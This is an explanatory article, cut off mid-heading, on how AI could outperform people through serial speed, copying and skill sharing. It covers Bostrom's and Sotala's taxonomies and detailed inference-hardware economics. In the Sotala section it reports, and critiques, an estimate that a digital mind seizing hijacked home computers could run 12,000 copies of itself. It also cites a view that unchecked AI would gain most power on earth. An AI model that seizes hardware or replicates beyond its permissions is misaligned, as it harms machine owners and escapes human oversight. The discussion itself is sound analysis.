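# Superhuman AI without superior general intelligence: speed, shared information and cheap specialised skills

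## The claim, and the ways an AI can exceed humans

Superhuman AI without superior general intelligence is the idea that an AI could outperform people, perhaps by a very wide margin, while reasoning no better than a capable person. General intelligence means the ability to learn and solve problems across many unfamiliar domains, rather than skill at particular tasks. The AI could exceed people by running much faster than a brain, by sharing information among many copies of itself faster than people can talk, or by learning specialised skills more easily than people, who need years of schooling and practice. This is a weaker claim than the one in most writing about advanced AI, which expects machines to surpass people by having more general intelligence.

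The AI considered here reasons no better per step than a capable person. Given the same information, tools and number of reasoning steps, its answer would be no better than the person's. This is a simplifying assumption that helps isolate how much the AI's other advantages could achieve alone. No existing system fits it exactly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes current abilities as "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but have trouble counting the objects in an image.

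The claim also does not require an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which each generation of AI is better at producing the next.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a system that learned only by imitating people might still exceed the human level. Developers train such a system on nearly all sources of written text, so it could plan with a breadth of knowledge that no individual has. It could also carry out its plans faster, hand large searches to specialised algorithms, and replicate. Speed, tools and replication require no thought that a human could not have had. Breadth is harder to separate from general intelligence, because a person who knew that much would probably reason better too.

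### How the systems work

The AI systems discussed here are mostly neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Numbers called weights control those operations and store what the network has learned. The network also computes temporary numbers, called activations, while it processes an input.

Training sets a language model's weights, and the basic exercise is to predict the next token in a stretch of text. A token is the unit of text such models work in, roughly three quarters of an English word. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network predicts well and has also learned grammar, facts and a good deal of problem-solving.

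Running the finished model is called inference. The model produces one token at a time, computing each from all the text so far. It can't compute a token until it has produced the one before, so a single running model has a serial speed, which engineers usually give in tokens per second. Buying more computers does not automatically raise this speed.

Developers usually train a model further after the first round of training. Fine-tuning trains it on a narrower task. Reinforcement learning lets the model try things and adjusts its weights according to a reward signal, such as whether a program it wrote passes its tests. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements come increasingly from work after the initial training, including a technique in which the model uses more computing power at inference to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The same weights often give a better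 answer when the model takes more steps, so reasoning ability is not simply fixed, and a fast system can use its speed to give better answers without any single step getting better.

A model's weights are numbers in a file, and an operator can run a second copy of the model by loading the same file onto another set of chips. The two copies start out identical and diverge as they receive different text. What a copy learns during a task usually stays in that text and in its activations, and the weights don't change until somebody trains them again. A copy can share what it has learned by sending it to another copy while both are running, or a developer can add the new knowledge to the weights that all the copies use.

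Sample efficiency is how few examples or attempts a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A network with poor sample efficiency can still acquire a skill at low cost if examples are cheap and the computer processes them quickly. This is one reason the AI researcher François Chollet separates skill from intelligence.

### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. An ordinary mind running at a thousand times normal speed meets that definition only if "smarter" includes "faster". His book *Superintelligence* (2014) deals with this ambiguity by dividing the concept into speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

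A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) repeats Bostrom's example of a computer emulation of a human brain. At ten thousand times biological speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would get through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The sums are right. A four-hour afternoon at ten thousand times speed gives the emulation about four and a half years. Bostrom adds that the fast mind could watch a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours. That is a little generous, as a fall of one metre takes about 0.45 seconds, or an hour and a quarter at that speed, but the example shows that speeding up a mind does not speed up the physical events around it.

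Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College, doubted that speed has much to do with intelligence. He argued that a pattern-recognising system needs efficient and reliable retrieval from a large memory, and that anyone can increase raw speed by adding processors in parallel. His doubt is no objection to the weaker claim, under which a faster mind is no cleverer. His point about processors fails for a chain of thought in which every step depends on the last, because running processors in parallel does not shorten it.

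A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser intellects. *Collective superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives Bostrom's condition that the whole must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains how this form differs from speed superintelligence. A collective does best at work that divides into parts, but communication between its members adds overhead, and it cannot finish any single part as fast as one quick mind could. For example, one person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the usual time, while ten people at normal speed finish only a little sooner than one.

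Companies and governments are also slow compared with the people in them. In the guide's example, a shop employee can stop a thief on the spot, but the chain that owns the shop can help only through what it did months earlier, when it wrote the procedures and decided to post somebody at the door.

The weaker claim leaves out quality superintelligence. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* defines it, following Bostrom, as a system that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom uses animals as a comparison. A dog would still not do algebra if given more time or the help of more dogs.

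The speed route and the shared-information route therefore fit clearly into Bostrom's scheme, though a system can be superhuman in a way that matters without meeting his requirement that it vastly outperform every institution on earth. The specialised-skills route fits none of his three forms. The nearest thing is what *AI as IA* (2025) describes as Bostrom's "domain-specific" superintelligence, a program that far surpasses people within one field and is useless outside it. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is one example, and AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, is a somewhat broader one. The specialised-skills route would involve a reasoner of ordinary general ability that can keep adding skills of this kind. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI research should aim for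 something close to this. It proposes judging systems by how quickly they acquire new skills, without requiring them to master everything that humans do.

Bostrom's distinctions between forms of superintelligence may not last once such a system exists. He separates a form's direct reach, the tasks it is good at, from its indirect reach, the tasks it could eventually manage by building something else. He thinks all three forms have the same indirect reach, since each could in time produce the others. If so, a fast but ordinary mind could be a starting point for a smarter one. The weaker claim is about what such a mind could do before that happens, or if it never happens.

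### Sotala's catalogue

Two years before Bostrom's book, Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) gave a longer list of ways a mind running on a computer might outperform a human one. ("Uploads" are human minds transferred to a computer.) Sotala sorted them into hardware advantages, self-improvement advantages, co-operative advantages and human handicaps, meaning faults in human thinking that a machine might lack. About half of the list concerns ways an AI could exceed people without reasoning better than they do.

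| Entry in Sotala's list | What it would give a digital mind | Needs better reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Serial power | Thought on a faster timescale | No |
| Parallel power and memory | More lines of thought at once | Not necessarily |
| Improved algorithms | More efficient or less error-prone thinking | Yes, in most cases |
| New mental modules | Purpose-built faculties for particular domains | Partly |
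| Modifiable motivation | No boredom, fatigue or burnout | No, but it is a matter of stamina |
| Copyability | Many workers from one | No |
| Perfect co-operation | No conflict of interest between copies | No, but it depends on their goals |
| Superior communication | Faster and less ambiguous exchange | No |
| Transfer of skills | One copy learns, the others receive | No |
| Freedom from human biases | Sounder judgement | Yes |

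Small differences in serial power add up. Sotala points out that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month of thinking every year, and would outcompete any rival with equal skills and resources.

Parallel power is less straightforward because the part of a job that must run in sequence limits the speed-up, as the computer scientist Gene Amdahl argued in 1967. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, then *n* processors complete the job faster than one by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). If nine tenths of a job can be divided, for example, a thousand processors give a speed-up of about 9.9, and even a million cannot get it past 10. Sotala replies, following John Gustafson, that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems, and that in practice the divisible part grows. He also suggests that parallel power could act like a larger working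 memory, allowing more considerations to be weighed at each decision. That is arguably better reasoning, so it fits less well among the advantages that don't require superior general intelligence.

The argument from copyability compares the cost of raising a human worker with the cost of copying a digital mind. Raising a child in the United States cost between 216,000 and 252,000 dollars over 18 years, according to the figures that Sotala used, and productive work may not begin until the child's third decade. Copying a digital mind requires only access to the hardware that runs it. Sotala estimated that a mind that seized hardware illegally could run 12,000 copies of itself. The figure follows from his inputs. A volunteer computing project of the time drew about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second from 290,000 home computers, or 3.4 billion each. If home computers become a hundred times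 as powerful and the mind captures 350,000 of them (the highest estimate he cites for a network of hijacked machines), it would have about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, enough for 12,000 copies that each need 10<sup>13</sup>.

The estimate depends almost entirely on the last assumption. Sotala cites a requirement of at least 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second for a faithful emulation of a human brain, and the same stolen network could not run even one such emulation. Even at the lower figure, each copy would be spread over about thirty household machines, and the estimate does not include the delay in passing data between them.

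Legitimate copies are getting cheaper in any case. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate conservatively that better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year. If that continued, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and slightly less than a thousand dollars in ten. They stress that machine work of today's standard would become cheap and plentiful even without further breakthroughs in AI capability, which is the weaker claim stated in economic terms. They add that costs could fall less in practice, because useful work may come to require larger models and much of the new computing power may go to research instead of running copies.

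Sotala's remaining co-operative entries are about how copies of a mind could communicate and share skills. People can only listen or read so fast before they stop understanding, and they misunderstand one another because they attach different concepts to the same words. Copies of one mind would share their concepts from the start, and could exchange far more at once. Sotala also imagines a population in which one member masters a skill and passes it to the rest as a self-contained module. He says this depends on whether skills can be separated from the rest of the mind cleanly enough to be moved, which nobody knew in 2012.

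Improved algorithms and recursive self-improvement fall outside the claim because they amount to an intelligence explosion, in which the digital mind corrects an inefficiency in its own workings and uses each improvement to find more. Freedom from bias also falls outside, since a mind that avoids overconfidence and wishful thinking is a better reasoner. New mental modules can fall on either side. A mind that redesigns its own architecture is improving itself, but a module that comes from ordinary training on a narrow task is a specialised skill.

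Greater serial speed alone can still lead to an explosion. Sotala describes a "speed explosion" in which digital researchers design faster computers, move onto them, and then design the next generation in less time, without any improvement in their reasoning. The cycle continues until it is limited by something they can't speed up, such as the time it takes to build the computers.

### Power without intelligence

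Following the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, Sotala defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He ties it to mental faculties, so it is too narrow to cover all these advantages. For the broader measure he uses the term optimization power, which is an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, whatever the source of that ability. Sources include allies, resources and the ability to obtain more of them.

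Imagine two copies of the same model, one running on a single rented server and the other with ten thousand servers, a bank account and a few hundred employees. Both would answer any one question equally well because they have the same weights, but the second could do far more in the world.

An AI's optimization power can also grow through copying, without any copy becoming more intelligent. A copy that earns more than its hardware costs can pay for another copy, which can do the same. Sotala, drawing on the economist Robin Hanson, says that copying stays profitable until competition among the copies pushes each one's wage down to the cost of running it. Each copy is then poor, but the group controls a great deal of wealth, and its ability to use that wealth depends on whether the copies co-operate.

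Sotala discusses James Bach's argument that corporations, churches and governments are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AI would only give them more of what they have. Sotala agrees that an organisation can think about more things in parallel by adding people. But it cannot make any of them think faster or copy a skill from one employee to another, and as it grows it becomes less efficient and easier for small interest groups to capture. How much this matters depends on whether large groups of AI copies avoid these problems, and Sotala had no such groups to observe.

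The line between intelligence and power is less crisp than these examples suggest. Legg and Hutter's definition goes by results, and in any environment with a deadline the faster of two otherwise identical minds gets better results. By that standard it is the more intelligent one. For anyone who uses the word in this way, "superhuman without being more intelligent" will sound like a contradiction, and the disagreement is about vocabulary. Holding reasoning per step fixed gets round it. (Bostrom uses "optimization power" in another sense, for the effort that goes into making a system smarter, as in the part of his book that *Superintelligence 6* covers.)

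### Language as a one-time gain

A common argument that AI will become much more intelligent than people starts by comparing humans with other animals. Humans build computers and go to space, and chimpanzees do not, so the range of possible intelligence must be wide. It would be a strange coincidence if humans were at the top of that range, so machines should pass the human level and keep improving.

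Joar Skalse disputes the first step in *How Smart Are Humans?*, a post he labels free speculation. Only humans have complex language, which lets them exchange ideas and build up knowledge over generations, and this might account for most of the difference in achievement between humans and other animals. Skalse hypothesises that humans have an innate capacity for language but are otherwise only modestly more intelligent than other primates, by a factor of perhaps 1.5. A species can acquire language only once, so if language explains the human leap, AI has no second leap of the same kind to make, and the result might be "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

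The direct evidence is thin. Skalse mentions children who grew up without human company and did not seem much better than animals at solving problems, but neglect and isolation damage development in many ways besides the lack of words. He concedes this about the best-known case, Genie, a girl who spent her first thirteen years in isolation. He says his argument depends only on the premise that language is a large advantage, whether or not extra intelligence comes with it, rather than on such cases. He would not be surprised if orangutans with language eventually outcompeted humans without it. If that is possible, the record of human achievement is a poor guide to how intelligent humans are.

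A commenter on the post objected that communication takes place in the brain and is part of intelligence, and asked whether a monkey with perfect language could learn calculus. Skalse's hypothesis implies that the monkey might come surprisingly close, which many readers will take as a reason to doubt the hypothesis.

A different reply is that even if humans gained their advantage by passing on knowledge, as Skalse argues, machines should gain a larger one, because human language is a primitive way of doing it. A great scientist can spend years teaching a student and still fail to produce an equal, whereas a digital scientist can be copied without loss. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) similarly argues that human experts die and their successors begin again with ever longer training, while what an AI has learned is never reset. The reply to Skalse also argues from evolution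 that humans probably have an early and crude version of whatever gave them their advantage, since they took over the planet about as soon as they were able to.

The claim about copying is well supported, because weights are data that can be copied. The reply's suggestion that digital minds might also merge is conjecture, and its author acknowledges that the ability to merge doesn't come automatically, as the ability to copy does. The evolutionary argument gives a reason to think that better channels than language are possible, but it doesn't show how much better they would be or how hard they would be to build.

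Skalse accepts most of this. He writes that even AIs equivalent to simulated humans would have the advantages of being copied and run faster, and he sees no plausible scenario in which unchecked AI systems don't end up with most of the power on earth. He disagrees about where that power would come from, which he thinks matters for how people could control such systems. His hypothesis is therefore closer to a case for superhuman AI that doesn't depend on superior intelligence than to a case against superhuman AI. Another commenter thought that the distinction disappears at the extremes, because a genius running ten thousand times faster, on ten thousand processors at once, with instant access to the internet, is simply a god.

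Skalse's second reason for not expecting godlike AI comes from the theory of computation. Drawing conclusions from data is a computational task, and some such tasks stay hard however clever the method. The human brain may already be close to the best achievable trade-off for many of them. A participant in the discussion pointed out that a 2000 paper in *Nature* described the benefits of the ReLU, a simple network component, and the field ignored it for about a decade. The participant argued that a better mind would surely have noticed. Skalse replied that hindsight makes such things look easy, and that any reasoner facing a mass of data has to skim most of it, so even an ideal machine would miss obvious things.

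Evidence from human forecasters suggests that it is possible to predict events better than ordinary experts do, but only up to a limit that more thought would not raise. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) draws on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. The best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead, and they outdid professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. But in Tetlock's earlier study of long-range political forecasts, experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that this was because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. Where that is true, a faster AI would reach the same uncertain answer sooner, and sharing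 information among ten thousand copies of it would not improve the answer.

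## How fast an AI can be made to run

A language model's serial speed depends on how long its hardware takes to produce one token. Vendors claim that their fastest services produce between several hundred and about two thousand tokens per second. That is plausibly tens or hundreds of times as fast as human thought, though the conversion is rough. This speedup is far smaller than the factor of millions suggested by comparing the speeds of neurons and transistors.

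### Producing one token

A language model's layers have to run in order because each takes the previous layer's output as its input. Most models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do a great many multiplications at once. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, models this process mathematically. Epoch AI's online summary of the paper divides the time per token into four parts: fetching weights from memory, doing the arithmetic, sending results between chips, and latency, which is a fixed delay for starting any operation or message. On a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, one standard way of combining results across chips takes 30 microseconds even if the result is a single byte. The total time is less than the sum of the four parts because a chip can fetch some weights while it multiplies others.

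In the simplest case, with one chip and a short text, Erdil's formula is

time per token = max(*W*/*B*, 2*Nb*/*C*)

where *W* is the size of the weights in bytes, *B* is the number of bytes per second the chip can read from memory, *N* is the number of weights, *b* is the number of requests the chip handles together, and *C* is the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second. The first term is the time for fetching weights and the second is the time for arithmetic.

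The smallest version of Llama 3, a family of models whose weights Meta has published, has 8 billion weights of two bytes each, or 16 GB. An H100 chip reads 3.3 terabytes per second, so fetching the weights for each token takes 4.8 milliseconds. With a single request, the arithmetic for each token is 16 billion operations, which takes 16 microseconds at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Fetching the weights therefore takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic, and the chip produces about 200 tokens per second.

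An H100 has 80 GB of memory, and reading all of it takes 24 milliseconds. A chip that had to do this for every token would produce about 42 tokens per second. An operator can go faster by dividing a model among several chips so that each has less to read. Erdil uses the figure to show that memory capacity stops mattering above about 42 tokens per second, because a chip cannot read its whole memory for each token at that speed.

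### Why adding chips stops helping

To divide a model, engineers give each chip a slice of every layer's weights. Each chip then fetches only its own slice, but the chips have to combine their partial results before the next multiplication can start. An ordinary layer needs about four of these exchanges. As the number of chips grows, more of them take part in each exchange and the exchange takes longer. Erdil's simplified formula for *n* chips is

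time per token = 2*Lrh*(√*n* − 1) + *W*/(*nB*)

where *L* is the number of layers, *r* is the number of exchanges per layer, and *h* is the time for one hop between neighbouring chips, about a microsecond at best. The second term shrinks as chips are added, but the first grows.

The table applies this formula to the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, which has 80 layers and takes up 140 GB. The first row is hypothetical because the model would not fit on one chip.

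| H100 chips | Fetching weights (ms) | Exchanging results (ms) | Tokens per second, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 160 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 19.6 | 50 |

The AI runs fastest on 26 H100s, so buying more would not speed it up. The last row understates the speed with a thousand chips, because engineers would connect that many in a pattern that needs fewer hops. The speed would still be limited.

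Real systems are slower than the simplified formula implies. Erdil's fuller model allows about 4 microseconds to start each operation and 6.8 to start each exchange. The language model here needs 320 of each per token, so these delays alone add up to 3.5 milliseconds and would keep it below 300 tokens per second. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt worked out in 2022 that, without any such delays, an operator could quadruple the speed each time the cost per token doubled, with no limit.

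With the best number of chips, the simplified formula gives a time per token of roughly 3(*Lrh*)<sup>2/3</sup>(*W*/*B*)<sup>1/3</sup>, so speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Larger models also have more layers. If the number of layers grows as the fourth root of the number of weights, speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights, so a model with a hundred times as many weights would run at about a tenth of the speed.

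Both rules fit the available data fairly well. Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. The largest was about 67 times the size of the smallest and took eight times as long, close to the 8.2 predicted by the square-root rule. For memory bandwidth, Erdil compares Nvidia's H100 with a Groq chip that reads memory 24 times as fast. The cube-root rule predicts a speed-up of 2.9, and Groq's service was generally two to three times as fast as the best one on Nvidia chips.

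The square-root rule means developers can also raise speed by making models smaller. If they can get the same ability into a quarter of the weights, the model should run about twice as fast. Storing each weight in half as many bits cuts the time per token by only about 20%, and it can make the model less accurate.

These figures all assume short texts. As a model writes, the hardware stores some activations for every earlier token and rereads them for each new one. For Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, this adds 36 GB of reading per token to the 244 GB of weights once the text is 100,000 tokens long, which increases reading time for a single request by about 15%. But every request has its own stored activations, so with more than about seven such requests at a time, the chips spend longer reading activations than weights. A long train of thought is therefore slower and more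 expensive per token than a short one.

### Why speed costs money

When a chip fetches a weight, it can use that weight for a whole batch of requests before it fetches the next. For an H100 and two-byte weights, the formula for a single chip gives an ideal batch of about 300 requests, the size at which arithmetic takes as long as fetching. Up to that size, extra requests add almost no time, and each customer pays for a small share of the fetching.

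Fast service needs smaller batches because the data that chips send one another grows with the number of requests. Erdil's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, show how expensive this can get. With eight H100s at two dollars an hour each and a batch of 58, the model produces 61 tokens per second for each user at $1.31 per million tokens. Its maximum speed is 122 tokens per second, which takes 48 chips working on a single request. Those chips cost $96 an hour and produce about 439,000 tokens an hour, or roughly $219 per million. Doubling the speed therefore multiplies the price by about 170. The same 48 chips could run nearly 350 copies at half the speed. This is an extreme case, since a batch of two or three would run almost as fast and split the cost between requests, but it shows why nobody sells the maximum speed at an ordinary price.

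Customers seem to value speed highly. To reproduce the speeds that providers were offering, Erdil had to assume that a token's value to a customer rises with about the cube of the speed at which it arrives.

Commercial prices show the same trade-off over a smaller range. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a million output tokens from the model cost $50 at the standard rate, $25 with slower processing and $100 in Fast mode. Vercel, a software company that routes developers' requests to many AI providers, publishes median speeds. In early September 2026, within days of the model's release, Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra* listed 47 tokens per second for standard service and its *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* listed 84, so customers were paying twice as much for about 1.8 times the speed. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 runs up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price, according to TecAdmin's *November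 2026 AI Models* (2026).

### Ways to go faster

Speculative decoding lets a large model work on several tokens at once instead of finishing each one before starting the next. A small, fast model first drafts several tokens. The large model can then check them all in a single pass, because the draft supplies the earlier tokens it needs to check each later one. Checking five tokens takes little longer than producing one, since the chips fetch the weights only once and have spare capacity for the extra arithmetic.

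The check compares the probability *p* that the large model gives a drafted token with the probability *q* that the small model gave it. The program accepts the token with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is at least as large as *q*. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave a lower probability than the large model does. The output has exactly the same probability distribution as text written by the large model alone, so this method makes the large model faster without changing how well it reasons.

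If each drafted token has an 80% chance of acceptance, a draft of five gives an average of (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>)/(1 − 0.8), or about 3.4 tokens per check. If the small model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one, drafting five tokens and checking them takes as long as 1.5 ordinary passes, so the speed rises by a factor of about 2.2. Erdil measured acceptance rates between 70% and 90% for pairs of Llama models. In his calculations, speculative decoding roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 to 71 tokens per second, while raising the cost per token by 12%.

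The second method is to put the memory on the chip. Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, each with 44 GB of fast memory. As the company's Joyce Er explains in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), the weights never leave the wafers, and each token passes through the layers from one wafer to the next. Amazon has taken the same approach with its Trainium3SR chip, announced in December 2026. The Korea Times' *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference* (2026) reports that a group of these chips can hold an entire model in on-chip memory.

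On-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon, so holding a large model in it requires many chips. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would need 23 Cerebras wafers for the weights alone. When OpenAI began using Cerebras hardware, it said in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) that GPUs still produced the most cost-effective tokens for broad use.

Amazon's figures also suggest that faster memory alone can't raise speeds much further. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* gives a memory bandwidth of 41 petabytes per second for a complete system, more than 12,000 times that of one H100. Amazon's Ergo model, which runs on it, has 1.1 trillion weights but uses only 55 billion of them for each token, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026). At one byte per weight, the whole system could read those in 1.3 microseconds.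 Only the chips that hold the current layer are busy at any moment, but even if they make up just a hundredth of the system, reading the weights takes about 0.13 milliseconds. At Amazon's top speed, Ergo takes 0.45 milliseconds per token, so most of that time is probably spent on communication between chips and fixed delays. Similarly, Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) compares AI hardware by its memory and communication between chips as well as its arithmetic.

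A diffusion language model fills a stretch of text with placeholders or random tokens, then revises the whole stretch at once over several passes through the network until it reads properly. If it settles 256 tokens in 32 passes, it averages eight tokens per pass. Tokens settled in the same pass are chosen independently of one another, so using too few passes leads to mistakes. A diffusion model also has its own weights and training, so its speed doesn't show how fast an existing model could run.

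### The speeds on offer

OpenAI says that GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which it released in February 2026, produces more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware. Part of that speed comes from its being a smaller, less capable version of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software.

OpenAI claimed in August to have removed that trade-off. Its *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model, would run on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, or up to 14 times the standard speed. Er says that this involves no loss of quality. If so, it is close to what Bostrom meant by a speed superintelligence, the same mind running faster, though here the mind is a language model and the speedup is modest. The ordinary Fast mode made the same model up to 2.5 times faster, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*.

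Both Ultrafast figures are maximums given by the vendor. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol hasta 14 veces* points out that OpenAI published no method that would show how many requests reach them. It adds that token speed doesn't include the time spent reading the input, calling other software and communicating with outside systems.

That omitted time is substantial. Cerebras tested the service on GDPval, a set of tasks from professional office work, and Er reports that the work finished 5.6 times faster. If token generation ran 14 times faster throughout, Amdahl's formula implies that it had taken up about 88% of the original time. The other 12%, which did not get faster, would now account for nearly two thirds of the total. Alternatively, the service may seldom have reached the 14-times speedup.

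GPUs have since narrowed the gap with specialised hardware. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, says Nvidia's Blackwell chips run the newer GPT-6 Astra up to eight times faster than its standard mode. This is again the vendor's maximum. Harris gives no figure in tokens per second, but eight times Vercel's median of 47 would be about 375.

Amazon claims the highest speed. Hardwareluxx reports that Ergo produces more than 400 tokens per second on Amazon's ordinary Trainium3 chips and up to 2,200 in Turbo mode, where Trainium3 processes the input and Trainium3SR generates the answer. Both numbers come from Amazon, and Turbo mode is in limited preview.

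Independent measurements are lower. In July 2026 the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* was Mercury 2, a diffusion model from Inception, at 939 tokens per second. The next fastest ran at 436. None of the four fastest models was among the four most capable.

### From tokens to human thought

To compare these speeds with a person's, the table assumes that people think at 10 tokens, or about seven and a half words, per second. This figure is a common stand-in for the speed of thought. Epoch AI describes it as the old benchmark for an acceptable chatbot, because it was supposed to match the speed at which people read.

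| System | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 47 | 5 | Median of live traffic, Vercel |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | 84 | 8 | Median of live traffic, Vercel |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | up to 75 | Vendor maximum, OpenAI |
| Mercury 2 | 939 | 94 | Independent measurement, Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | over 100 | Vendor figure, OpenAI |
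| Ergo, Turbo mode | up to 2,200 | up to 220 | Vendor maximum from Amazon, Hardwareluxx |

At 75 times human speed, eight hours of thought takes about six and a half minutes, and a working year of 2,000 hours takes a little over a day.

The human figure could easily be several times too high or too low. Somebody talking at 150 words a minute produces 3.3 tokens per second, which would make 750 tokens per second 225 times human speed. A writer who finishes a thousand words in an eight-hour day averages one token every 22 seconds, which would put the ratio above 16,000. But the writer spends most of the day on thoughts that never reach the page, and much human thinking, such as judging the gap between two cars while driving, involves no words at all.

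The number of tokens a model needs for a given thought also varies. A token may be the word "the" or the decisive step in a proof, and the hardware spends about the same time on each. Models also differ in how much they write out. A model that needs half as many tokens solves a problem twice as fast at the same token rate. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra got better results than its predecessors on several tests while using substantially fewer tokens.

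In Cerebras's own tests, a model's lead in token speed was larger than its lead in finishing a task. By Er's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast produces tokens 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5. But it was only seven times as fast at completing the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, taking just over 11 hours against about 78, with comparable accuracy. Either it wrote more tokens per question or other delays reduced its lead. Token speed is therefore an unreliable guide to how two language models compare, and a worse one to how a language model compares with a person.

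A fast model also reaches the limit of its working memory sooner. Ergo can process at most a million tokens at once. A person producing 10 tokens per second would need nearly 28 hours to fill that, but Ergo, at 2,200 tokens per second, could do it in under eight minutes. It would then have to drop or summarise some of what it had written, and a summary can leave out something that turns out to matter.

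### The argument from neurons and transistors

An older argument gives much larger factors by comparing the components of brains and computers. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, as Bostrom notes in *Superintelligence*, while a processor's clock ticks about two billion times a second, or ten million times as often. Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than about 120 metres per second, more than two million times slower than light. If a mind ran faster by either factor, it would do years of human thinking every minute.

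Measured speeds are far below this because producing a token takes far more than one clock tick. At 1,000 tokens per second, a two-gigahertz processor ticks two million times for every token. During most of those ticks, it is fetching weights or waiting for other chips. A brain stores the strength of each connection at the connection itself, so it has nothing to fetch, and it can use an enormous number of connections at the same time.

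The Llama example shows roughly how a ten-million-fold speed advantage shrinks to a few dozen. At 235 tokens per second, the hardware takes 4.3 milliseconds per token to do 320 multiplications one after another, or about 13 microseconds each. A neuron that fires 200 times a second takes 5 milliseconds per step, so the computer is about 375 times faster per step. But at 10 tokens per second, a person has time for only about 20 neural steps per token, and the model uses 16 times as many. This reduces the computer's advantage to 375 divided by 16, or about 23, which is also the ratio of 235 to 10 tokens per second. One neuron firing is not equivalent to one multiplication of large tables of numbers, so the calculation only explains how the speed advantage shrinks.

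The component argument is better read as a limit on what hardware might eventually do. Signals in a cable cross a metre in about 5 nanoseconds, so 320 exchanges across a metre-wide machine would take only 1.6 microseconds if distance were the only cause of delay. That would allow about 600,000 tokens per second, ignoring the time needed for memory and arithmetic. Exchanges now take longer, mainly because of how chips, networks and software work, all of which engineers can improve.

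Speed at a fixed cost has improved slowly on ordinary GPUs. Erdil estimates that it rose by about 25% with each of three generations of Nvidia chips, up to the H100. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about ten generations. Moving to on-chip memory can give several generations' worth of gains at once, such as the jump from 400 to 2,200 tokens per second that Amazon claims for Ergo. Bostrom's example of an emulation running ten thousand times faster than a person is still a long way off. If human speed is taken as 10 tokens per second, the emulation would run at 100,000 tokens per second, about 45 times Amazon's maximum.

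## What more thinking in less time achieves

A faster AI can finish the same work sooner or do more reasoning before a deadline. Suppose a report is due in four hours and would take a person all of that time. At 75 times human speed, an AI could finish it in about three minutes, or it could use the full four hours to do 300 hours' worth of thinking and produce a better report. The time saved depends on how much of the work is thinking, and extra thinking improves the report only if the AI can turn it into progress.

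### How waiting limits a fast thinker

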